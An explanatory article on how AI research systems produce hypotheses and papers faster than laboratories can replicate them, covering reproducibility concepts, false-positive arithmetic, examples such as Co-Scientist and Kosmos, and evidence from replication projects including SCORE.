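# When AI Produces Scientific Results Faster Than Laboratories Can Replicate Them

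## What it means to test, reproduce and replicate a claim

Replication means asking a scientific question again with new data to see whether the earlier answer holds. Along with less demanding checks on data and analysis, it is one of the main ways scientists discover that a published claim is wrong. It requires laboratories, materials, months of skilled work and often patients. AI systems now produce hypotheses, data analyses and whole papers in hours or days, while cells, animals and patients respond no faster than before. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, ranks the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

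### One claim, from proposal to replication

Suppose an AI system reads several thousand papers on liver disease and proposes that an existing blood-pressure drug slows liver fibrosis, the scarring that builds up when a liver suffers lasting injury. The claim is still a hypothesis, a proposed answer that nobody has yet tested against new evidence. The argument for it may be excellent, but it rests entirely on measurements that other people made for other purposes.

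The first test of a hypothesis is the first experiment or observation that could show it to be wrong. Someone has to design the test to make that possible, by choosing the comparison, the outcome to measure and the result that would count against the hypothesis. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes machine-written hypotheses that sound scientific but imply no particular experiment. Current systems also tend to skip safeguards such as working out beforehand how large the experiment must be and disclosing every test they tried.

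Suppose a laboratory tests the proposal. It grows tiny clusters of human liver cells, adds a chemical signal that provokes scarring, gives half the clusters the drug, and measures the collagen-producing cells. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. They asked Google's AI co-scientist for hypotheses about fibrosis and tested the resulting drugs in such clusters, known as organoids. The system proposed three molecular targets. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, and one of those drugs, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment. The drug against the third target did not reduce scarring and was toxic. Two further targets, which one of the scientists had picked from the literature, also failed. Such a result can refute a hypothesis or leave it plausible. It cannot show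 that a drug helps patients, because a cluster of cells has no blood supply and no other organs, and Guan and colleagues note that many agents with promising early results later failed in human trials.

In the invented case the drug passes, and a hospital runs a trial with 200 patients. After a year, scarring has improved in 24 of the 100 patients on the drug and in 12 of the 100 on a placebo. The team publishes, and the claim becomes a finding, meaning a claim presented as supported by data. Publication usually means that a few reviewers found the written account convincing. Reviewers seldom rerun the analysis, and the account often lacks details a second laboratory would need. Errington, Denis and colleagues, in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, set out to repeat 193 experiments from prominent cancer papers and could not write a complete protocol for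 any of them without asking the original scientists for details.

There are three ways to check a claim, and scientists have long used their names interchangeably. The definitions here come from *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), by the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit that studies the quality of research.

Reproduction means running the same analysis again on the same data. A second group takes the trial's files and code and should arrive at 24 and 12. If it gets different numbers, there may be a mistyped number or a step that the paper left out. Getting the same numbers shows that the calculation is repeatable, but it could still be wrong. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a National Academies report that the US Congress requested, points out that an undetected error in code yields the same wrong answer on the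 second run. If the hospital's program had swapped the labels of the drug and placebo groups, every reproduction would swap them too.

A robustness check keeps the data and varies the analysis within reason. An analyst could exclude the fifteen patients who left the trial early or count them as not improved, and could choose whether to adjust for how badly scarred each liver was at the start. If the gap of twelve patients shrinks to four under an equally defensible choice, the finding depends on how the data were analyzed. But every analysis uses the same 200 people. If, by chance, the drug group included more of the patients who would have recovered anyway, neither reproduction nor a robustness check is likely to reveal it.

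Replicating a claim means testing it again with independent data, which for a drug trial requires recruiting new patients. No trial can repeat another exactly, since the patients, the doctors and the year all differ. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, therefore call a study a replication if any outcome would count as evidence about the original claim, so that agreement would raise confidence in it and disagreement would lower it. If another team tested the drug in children with a rare inherited liver disease, and a negative result would not lower anyone's confidence in the original claim, the study would be exploring how far the claim extends rather than replicating it.

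The three checks can also give different results in practice. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE, a programme that applied all three to published social and behavioural research. About half of the replications succeeded. Measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related, so passing one check is weak evidence that a claim would pass another.

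### Why one positive study is weak evidence

Chance alone can produce a gap of 24 against 12. If the drug did nothing, about 3 trials in 100 would show a gap at least that large. Statisticians call this proportion the p-value, and researchers in many fields conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 5 in 100. A p-value of 3 in 100 does not mean that the drug has a 97% chance of working, and Colquhoun (2014) uses whole numbers to explain why in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*.

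In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidate drugs, 100 work, so the prior (the share that work) is 10%. Each drug gets one trial with a statistical power of 80%, meaning that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The trials detect 80 of the 100 working drugs and miss 20, which are false negatives. Of the 900 drugs that don't work, 5% cross the significance threshold by chance, giving 45 false positives. So 125 drugs look successful, but 45 of them, or 36%, don't work.

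The result changes a lot with the assumptions. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* repeats the example with a power of 30%, which is common in neuroscience, and then with a pool in which 40% of the hypotheses are true. The table adds a pool in which only 1% are true. The threshold is 5% throughout.

| True hypotheses per 1,000 | Power | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
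|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| 400 | 30% | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

The quality of the hypotheses matters more than the strength of the experiment, so it is important to know whether an AI system that proposes ten times as many hypotheses also proposes better or worse ones.

All these figures are optimistic because Colquhoun assumes properly randomised trials, one outcome fixed in advance, and publication of every result. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, had already argued that flexible analysis, financial interest and competition between teams further reduce the share of findings that are true.

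If researchers repeat all 125 positive trials with new patients and the same power, 64 of the 80 working drugs succeed again, along with about 2 of the 45 useless ones. About 97% of the drugs that succeed twice really work. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked this out in general form and found that a few positive replications raise confidence considerably, provided that the replications are large enough and researchers do not hide the negative ones.

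### What a failed replication leaves open

By the same arithmetic, a failed replication does not prove that a drug doesn't work. In that second round, 59 drugs fail to repeat their success, but 16 of them do work, so roughly one failure in four is a false negative. If the replications had a power of only 30%, 99 drugs would fail, and 56 of those would be drugs that work.

Replicators can have low power without knowing it if the original study overstated the effect. Small studies that reach significance tend to overstate effects, because they reach it only when the observed effect happens to be large. In Colquhoun's simulations, significant results from studies with about 20% power overstated the true effect nearly twofold. Errington and colleagues aimed for at least 80% power to detect the effect reported in the original paper, so their real power would have been lower where that effect was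 inflated.

The case of cenicriviroc, a drug for scarring in fatty-liver disease, was much like the invented one. In *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of cenicriviroc for treatment of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, Friedman, Ratziu and colleagues (2018) gave 289 patients the drug or a placebo. After a year, scarring had improved in 20% of those on the drug and 10% of those on placebo (p = 0.02). Scarring was a secondary outcome, and on the main one, a score of disease activity, the drug did no better than placebo. Anstee, Neuschwander-Tetri and colleagues (2024) then made scarring the main outcome of a far larger trial at the same dose, reported in *Cenicriviroc Lacked Efficacy to Treat Liver Fibrosis in Nonalcoholic Steatohepatitis*. Among the 1,293 patients in its first part, scarring improved in 22.3% of those on the drug and 25.5% of those on placebo. The margin of error rules out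 an effect close to the earlier doubling.

The reason for the early result is less clear. *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of drug programmes, leaves three explanations open: biopsies may not track how patients fare, the early signal may not have been a lasting effect of the drug, or too little of the drug may have reached the liver. The biopsy explanation does not fit well with the larger trial, which itself failed on a one-year biopsy measure. The simplest explanation seems to be that the smaller trial's result arose by chance, but nobody established how much of the drug the liver needed or received.

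Sometimes a replication fails even though the original finding is right. Otto Loewi showed in frogs that the vagus nerve releases a substance that slows the heart, evidence that nerves signal chemically. Later attempts to repeat the experiment failed, including his own. Nosek and Errington recount that the season was the cause. Loewi had used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs respond much less to the substance. The failures revealed a condition that the claim depended on.

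### Three kinds of AI output

AI systems turn out proposals, findings and papers, and these enter the sequence of checks at different points.

A proposal or prediction, such as a candidate molecule or a new use for an old drug, needs a first test before there is anything to replicate. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe the system that Guan's team used in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. They applied it to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, then gave oncologists 30 top-ranked candidates for one form of leukaemia. Five were tested in the laboratory, and three inhibited the cancer cells. They call large-scale experimental validation infeasible and describe their cell experiments as a viability check. In this case AI does outrun the laboratory, because it produces hypotheses faster than experiments can test them.

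Other systems draw findings from existing data. Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) takes a dataset and a goal, works for up to 12 hours and writes a report. Experts checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing the system's code. They could reproduce 85.5% of the statements that rested on data analysis, but judged only 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted evidence to be accurate. Since the experts used their own analyses, the exercise falls somewhere between reproduction and a robustness check. In one run, Kosmos reached almost the same numbers as a human team from the same measurements of mouse brains. This is not a replication by the definitions above, although Mitchener and colleagues call it one. It involved no new mice, so any oddity in the original animals would distort both analyses. Keeping up with findings like these takes both analysts to reproduce them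 and laboratories to replicate them.

Written papers are the most finished product and can be the most misleading about how much checking has been done. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, built a system that picks an idea in machine learning, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the manuscript. They submitted three manuscripts to a conference workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. They list wrong implementations of the main idea and inaccurate citations among the common faults. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that generated code may run without trouble while carrying out the wrong algorithm. A reproduction would only run that code again, so someone has to read it to find the error. A replication would then try the method on fresh data. None of this checking requires laboratory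 work, so in this case AI outpaces reviewers and programmers more than laboratories.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) uses the term "verification gap" for the difference between what science produces and what people can verify. The gap includes both untested hypotheses and unreplicated findings. The main harm from leaving a hypothesis untested is delay. If the blood-pressure drug works, patients go without it in the meantime. An unreplicated finding, however, can already be used by doctors, built on by other scientists, and absorbed from the literature by AI systems, which is why Gottweis and colleagues warn that Co-Scientist may pass on irreproducible results. Scientists have always tolerated some unreplicated findings because they expect the errors that matter to be found eventually. It is unclear whether that expectation still holds when the number of claims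 rises much faster than the number of tests, and how much people will have built on false claims before anyone finds the errors.

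## How many claims AI systems now produce

Nobody keeps a count of the claims that AI systems produce. The available measurements are partial: developers' figures for single systems, studies of published papers, and surveys and usage logs that record how scientists work. The largest numbers by far are for hypotheses, and the measured growth in published findings is smaller.

### Proposals

Google's Co-Scientist, the system behind the liver-fibrosis experiment, illustrates why hypotheses have become easy to produce. A scientist types in a research goal in ordinary language and any constraints, such as the laboratory techniques available. A supervisor program divides the work among several agents, each a copy of Google's language model Gemini with its own instructions. The Generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists. The Reflection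 agent looks for faults in them. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner from each, and the Evolution agent rewrites and improves them. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, and the Meta-review agent provides a high-level analysis that feeds into the next round.

The pairwise comparisons produce Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of wins under the standard formula is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a hypothesis with a 200-point lead should win about three in four comparisons. Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals and split each run into ten equal parts. The best hypotheses' ratings kept rising through the runs, and the team saw no sign of a ceiling. A laboratory can therefore get hypotheses with higher ratings by buying more computing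 time.

The rating only records which hypothesis a language model prefers, and no step in the loop adds a new measurement. Gottweis and colleagues found that the Reflection agent needed web search to filter out hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible. They also asked experts to do a blind comparison of several AI systems' output on 11 biomedical problems. The experts preferred Co-Scientist's hypotheses, but they too judged them without testing them in experiments.

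The best-known demonstration concerns antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain parasitic pieces of DNA move between species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that these pieces take tails from different viruses and use them to enter new hosts. According to Google DeepMind, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist in 2024 and within two days received five ranked explanations, the first of which matched his team's answer. Surprised, he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

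*New Scientist* reported in 2025, however, that Co-Scientist could draw on a 2023 paper by the same group, which already described these elements taking tails from viruses. Penadés thought that all the pieces had been published and the system had put them together. That is still useful, but anyone could recognise the right answer only because his laboratory had already done the experiments. He also told the BBC that the other four explanations from the two days of computing made sense, and that his team had never considered one of them and was now working on it.

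In the liver-fibrosis study, two of Co-Scientist's three picks succeeded and neither of the scientist's two did, but five picks is a very small sample. If all five had been equally promising and exactly two worked, both successes would have been among Co-Scientist's three picks 30% of the time by chance.

Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, also interprets the results of the experiments it proposes. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the retina's support cells clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested a first batch in cultured cells. Robin analysed the data, recommended a follow-up measurement of gene activity and proposed more drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.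 Ripasudil increased debris clearance in the cells. The project took about two and a half months from conception to a submitted paper. People did all the laboratory work, so Robin saved time only between experiments.

The numbers are much larger in materials science. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner et al., 2023) describes GNoME, a neural network trained to predict a crystal's energy from the arrangement of its atoms. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by separating into other known compounds. The researchers used GNoME to screen candidates, checked the promising ones with a slower physics calculation, and added the results to the training data. This produced 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known crystals, of which about 381,000 remained stable when compared with the other new structures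 as well. The paper reports that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

That is about one in 3,000, but it is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. The 736 are evidence that the predictions can be right, but not of how many of the remaining structures can be made or are worth making. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. A laboratory that made ten of the 381,000 every day would need more than a century to finish, so chemists will have to leave nearly all of them untested.

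### Papers

Some AI systems add to the number of scientific findings by writing papers. The best known is the AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. A later version of it wrote the workshop manuscript that scored above the acceptance threshold. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *The AI Scientist* that the first version cost less than $15 per paper. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested that version independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They confirmed the low cost and needed only about three and a half hours of human work per paper, but 5 of the 12 experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors. Both studies used an early system, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. Other companies have since built similar systems, such as Carl, which the Autoscience Institute designed to generate ideas, test them and produce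 findings (Undark, 2026).

Far more papers come from people who use a language model as an assistant. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied about two million preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. They used a statistical detector to estimate when each author began writing with a language model, then compared that author's later output with that of similar authors who had not. Adopters posted about a third more papers on the main server for physics and computer science, and over 50% more on the servers for biology and for social science.

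An increase of a third to a half is large for a whole profession, but much smaller than the growth in hypotheses. It may also overstate the effect of the tools, since researchers with several papers nearly ready have more reason to adopt a writing assistant. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more complex prose went with a better chance of journal publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. Editors and reviewers who had used good writing as a rough sign of careful work can no longer rely on it.

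Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported a larger figure in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*. They found that scientists who use AI in their research publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, on a narrower range of topics. But their records go back to 1980, so much of the AI is older machine learning. They also compared different people, and well-funded, productive groups may have taken up AI sooner. Kusumegi's figures are the better guide to how using a language model affects one scientist's output.

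The number of published papers can rise quickly when they become very easy to produce, as happened with one open health dataset. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, or NHANES, combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of Americans, and anyone can download its data. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor, such as a vitamin level, to a single disease. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 by early October 2024.

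The format makes false positives likely. Suppose a dataset contains 500 possible factors and 50 diseases, which makes 25,000 pairs. Even if no factor were connected to any disease, about 1,250 pairs would pass the usual 5% threshold, and each could become a paper. Suchak and colleagues examined 28 of the papers, each linking a factor to depression. After a standard correction for the number of associations tested, 13 of the 28 remained significant. They suspect that AI tools and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced articles) contributed to the surge. The timing fits, but they could not show how any particular paper was written.

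### Whether the ideas are any good

More hypotheses would be welcome if the share of true ones did not fall. The most careful comparison of AI and human ideas comes from research on language models. In an earlier experiment, specialists had rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a human or AI-written idea. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

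Scores for both groups fell once the projects were completed, but significantly more for the AI ideas, on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. Reviewers of the finished projects noticed weaknesses, for example in the experiments, that reviewers of the proposals had missed. The experiment covered 43 projects in one field and used ideas from a 2024 model, so the size of the gap could easily be different today. Still, it gives a reason to distrust any ranking of untested ideas, including Co-Scientist's Elo ratings, because judges may reward qualities that don't lead to good results.

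*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers many more fields but does not test the ideas. In it, 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. Some came from the scientist's own paper, and AI models proposed others after receiving the paper's context and the puzzle it addressed. Weaker models tended to repeat similar ideas. No model proposed a null hypothesis, a claim that something has no effect, unless asked to, which is worrying because "no effect" is often the right answer. The small outside trials also had mixed results. In *When AI Does Science* (2025), one of three radiation-biology hypotheses from the Kosmos system held up well, one remained uncertain and one was false.

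The evidence from protein design is more favourable. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, often as a first step towards a drug, and laboratories can test for attachment fairly quickly. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that the company's models designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Depending on the set-up, 22% to 35% of individual designs attached, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic gives as typical. At those rates, finding 100 binders takes roughly 290 to 450 tests instead of 670 to 1,000. Anthropic chose the comparison, and other teams' targets may have been harder. But if the advantage is real, AI reduces the laboratory's workload in this case, because fewer tests go to designs that fail.

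### What scientists say about their backlogs

The most direct evidence that hypotheses are being generated faster than they are tested comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It draws on about 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, all sorted by the same list of scientific tasks. The Gemini records show that people use the chatbot mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. The inventory covers tools such as protein-structure predictors, which supply predictions and data in a particular discipline. Of the three sources, only the survey included questions about backlogs.

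About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% also said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift towards safer questions.

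Checking AI output uses up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. This checking is mostly desk work, such as reading code or looking up a citation, and it comes before the first test, so even when done well it can leave just as many experiments waiting.

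Scientists probably know whether their own list of untried ideas has become longer, so the survey is reasonable evidence of whether these lists are growing, but poor evidence of by how much. A scientist whose list grew from ten ideas to twelve gives the same answer as one whose list grew from ten to two hundred. The percentages don't identify the cause either, because a backlog also grows when a grant ends or a shared instrument is fully booked. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI. A separate international survey, which Aiken et al. (2026) cite, found that 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% the year before, and that only 22% of the American respondents expected the tools to improve the quality of their work.

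The estimates of time saved deserve more suspicion. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI on real programming tasks. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are much better, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

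*AI in Science* has 18 authors, 15 of whom list Google or Google DeepMind as an employer or affiliation. Google sells the systems that the study examines, so it has an interest in findings of large time savings. A growing backlog also suits Google, because it implies that the product works and that laboratories need to catch up. This does not make the answers false, but an independent team should repeat the survey with a random sample of scientists, and ask how many hypotheses are waiting as well as whether that number has risen.

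The survey also had no question about published findings that nobody has repeated, though it had one about hypotheses that scientists have yet to test.

### What the usage logs add

In November 2026, two other AI companies published studies of how scientists use their models. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed messages to ChatGPT for OpenAI, and Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) was a similar study. Their findings seem at first to conflict on how often scientists ask AI for ideas.

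| | Liao and colleagues (OpenAI) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Records | more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | 207,049 sessions on consumer plans |
| Most common use | reading and learning, 28% of the average scientist's messages | data analysis, 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 68% of scientists sent at least three such messages | 4.2% of Claude sessions and 2.1% of Claude Code sessions |
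| Survey | 251 participants | 528 scientists, mainly active AI users |

OpenAI's 68% and Anthropic's 4.2% differ mostly because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of sessions. The scientists in OpenAI's sample sent about 320 messages each on average, so someone could count toward the 68% by asking for ideas in less than 1% of their messages. The two results are compatible if many scientists ask for ideas occasionally and few do it all day. Anthropic also suggests that some idea generation may have taken place in sessions that its classifier labelled as something else.

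Scientists who ask ChatGPT about research ideas often start with their own, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the OpenAI study. In about 35% of the idea-related messages, the scientist supplied a specific problem, and in about 36%, an existing idea to refine. In about 23%, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose the research question. Most of this use therefore differs from Co-Scientist's tournaments, because the AI is helping a person develop a hypothesis they already had in some form. This could still lengthen the backlog, because a scientist can now turn a rough idea that would once have stayed in a notebook into a detailed proposal in an afternoon.

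The surveyed scientists estimated that their work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. The most common complaint was again the time it took to check and correct output, which 45.4% named as a difficulty. OpenAI's sample is no more representative than Google's. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) explains that scientists applied to join the programme and that the company planned to choose the first cohort by lottery. A lottery makes the winners representative only of the applicants, who had all asked for free access to AI. To protect privacy, software classified the messages without anyone reading them, so nobody could check the labels by hand. Outside researchers raise this limitation in 许's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026). In the same article, Liao says it remains unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers. Without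 that number, nobody can convert the logs into a count of new claims.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers spend an estimated 28.6% of their time gathering data, but that this task accounted for only about 12% of sessions. Much of the work is physical. If AI made every other part of research instantaneous while data gathering stayed as slow as it is now, the average project would finish roughly three and a half times sooner, and better models could not make it any faster. Anthropic's own scenarios reach 15 to 16 times today's research output if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that these scenarios rest on assumptions and are not forecasts, and that the figure applies to statistics and computer science, where researchers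 seldom have to wait for cells to grow.

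## How much replication science did before AI, and what it found

Scientists never replicated most of what they published, which makes the growth in AI-assisted claims more of a worry. Replications make up a few per cent of papers or less by most counts. In the large projects that tried to replicate published findings, about half of the attempts failed in the social sciences and more than half failed in laboratory biology.

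### Counting replications

The best-known count for psychology comes from Makel and colleagues (2012). *Replications in Psychology Research* searched everything that 100 leading journals had published since 1900 for the term "replication" and found it in about 1.6% of articles. In a closer check of 500 random articles, only 68% of those using the term reported an actual replication, which lowers the share to 1.07%. Most of these replications agreed with the original study, though agreement was significantly less common when the two had no author in common. *Facts Are More Important Than Novelty*, a similar study of education research by Makel and Plucker, found a share of only 0.13%, or about one article in 770.

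Newer counts of replications range from 0% to 5% of the articles examined. Clarke, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The prevalence of direct replication articles in top-ranking psychology journals*, counted only articles in which a close repeat of a published study was a main contribution. They found 169 among 84,834 articles from 2010 to 2021, or 0.2%, and 54 of the 88 journals had published none. In research on the teaching of computing, *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) reports 2.5% for 2019 to 2025, almost the same share as an earlier review of the field found. *Reproducible research practices, transparency, and open access data in the biomedical literature* reports 5% for 2015 to 2017, but that is 5 articles out of 97. *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models* reports no replications among 255 animal studies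 of opioid addiction.

Much of the variation comes from what people count. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* re-examines Makel's figure using 1,224 psychology articles, many of them sampled without a keyword search. Nearly 20% used "replication" or a similar word for an aim of the study, a method it copied or an earlier finding it re-examined. Database searches miss over 80% of such articles, because databases hold few details about each one. So the low counts probably understate how often scientists repeat something on the way to a new result. These incidental repeats are useful but weaker checks than dedicated replications, because a scientist whose repeat fails can drop it and write about something else.

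Scientists have little incentive to write dedicated replications. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated a study in her field and could not match its results. The New York Times (2026) reports that a journal rejected her paper for lacking novelty. Clarke and colleagues found that journals with a stated policy of considering replications were nearly eight times as likely to publish them, but only 31% of journals had such a policy.

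### From suspicion to measurement

Ioannidis's 2005 argument rested on assumptions, not repeated experiments. The first alarming data came from drug companies, which often repeat academic work before investing in it. In 2011 scientists at Bayer reported that their own results fully matched the published ones in only about a quarter of 67 projects. A year later Amgen reported confirming 6 of 53 landmark cancer papers. Neither company identified the papers, so outsiders could not examine the failures. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, then repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals and published the details in 2015. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues report in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (2026) that 36% of the 97 studies that originally reported a significant effect replicated. They put the average across this and later large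 projects at roughly 50%.

### SCORE

The most extensive evidence now comes from SCORE, the programme that applied all three kinds of check to social and behavioural research. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded it mainly to find out whether people or machines could predict which findings would replicate. Its 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to marketing.

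*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the replications. Teams started work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims. They used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. For 66 of the papers, the teams used existing data that the original study had not used. These replications succeeded about as often as those that collected new data.

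In their main test, Tyner and colleagues counted a claim as replicated if the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By that test, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers supplied many claims, so the team also calculated the rate with every paper weighted equally, which lowered it to 49.3%. The replications found no significant effect for about 40% of papers and a significant effect in the opposite direction for nearly 10%. The rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure is based on only 13 papers, and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

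The replications also found smaller effects. The median correlation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. That share typically fell from about 6% to 1%, which is close to nothing for many practical purposes.

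In the reproduction arm, reported in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers. The original researchers had made data available for 144 (24%), and the team could rebuild the datasets for another 38 from source data. The calculations in the other 418 papers could not be checked. The team tested 143 of the 182 papers with data. About 54% gave exactly the reported numbers, and 73.5% gave at least approximately the same results, usually within 15% of the original effect.

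According to the Center for Open Science, 77% of papers reproduced exactly when the original team had supplied both data and code, compared with 11% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Many of those failures may reflect an incomplete description of the method rather than a wrong result, but a reader can't tell which. Data availability also differed by field, at 54% in political science and 3% in education, according to an earlier manuscript by Miske and colleagues.

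Aczel and colleagues describe the robustness checks in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). They took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts test each claim on the original data, using methods the analysts chose themselves. In 74% of the reanalyses the analyst reached the original conclusion, in 24% they found no effect or nothing conclusive, and in 2% they found the opposite. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34% of the new estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.2. A published paper normally shows one analysis, so readers don't see this variation.

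### Laboratory biology

Surveys and psychology experiments are fairly easy to repeat. Experiments on cells and animals are harder, and the results so far are worse.

The cancer biology project that set out to repeat 193 experiments completed 50. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) reports that, across five criteria, 40% of 97 positive effects replicated, compared with 80% of 15 null effects, where the original study had reported no difference. The median effect in the replications was 85% smaller than in the original studies. The higher rate for null effects is only partly reassuring, because an experiment that is too small or badly run will also tend to find no difference.

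While the cancer project concentrated on prominent papers, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative drew on the ordinary output of Brazil's life scientists between 1998 and 2017. It picked experiments that used one of three common methods: a test of whether cultured cells are alive, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. The organisers assigned each of 60 experiments to three laboratories and withheld the original results. Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications. A committee that had not seen the outcomes then rejected 53 of these replications for faults such as departures from the protocol, leaving 90 valid replications of 45 experiments. Depending on the criterion, between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated. The two groups being compared differed by 80% in the median original experiment and by 8% in the replications.

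All four projects used statistical significance in the original direction as one of their criteria, so they can be compared on it. The last column allows only a rough comparison, because the projects measured effects on different scales.

| Project | What it repeated | Significant again in the same direction | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | studies from three leading journals | 36% | about half the original |
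| Cancer biology | experiments from prominent papers | 39% | 85% smaller |
| Brazil | experiments from a wide range of papers | 20% | 90% smaller |
| SCORE | papers from 54 social-science journals | 49% | 58% smaller |

### Why half failing does not mean half false

These rates can understate the share of published findings that are true, because a replication can miss a real effect. Suppose 100 teams each study an effect that really exists, and each study has 50% power. About 50 teams get a significant result and publish it. If other laboratories repeat those 50 studies at the same size, about 25 will succeed, which is a replication rate of 50% even though all the published findings are true.

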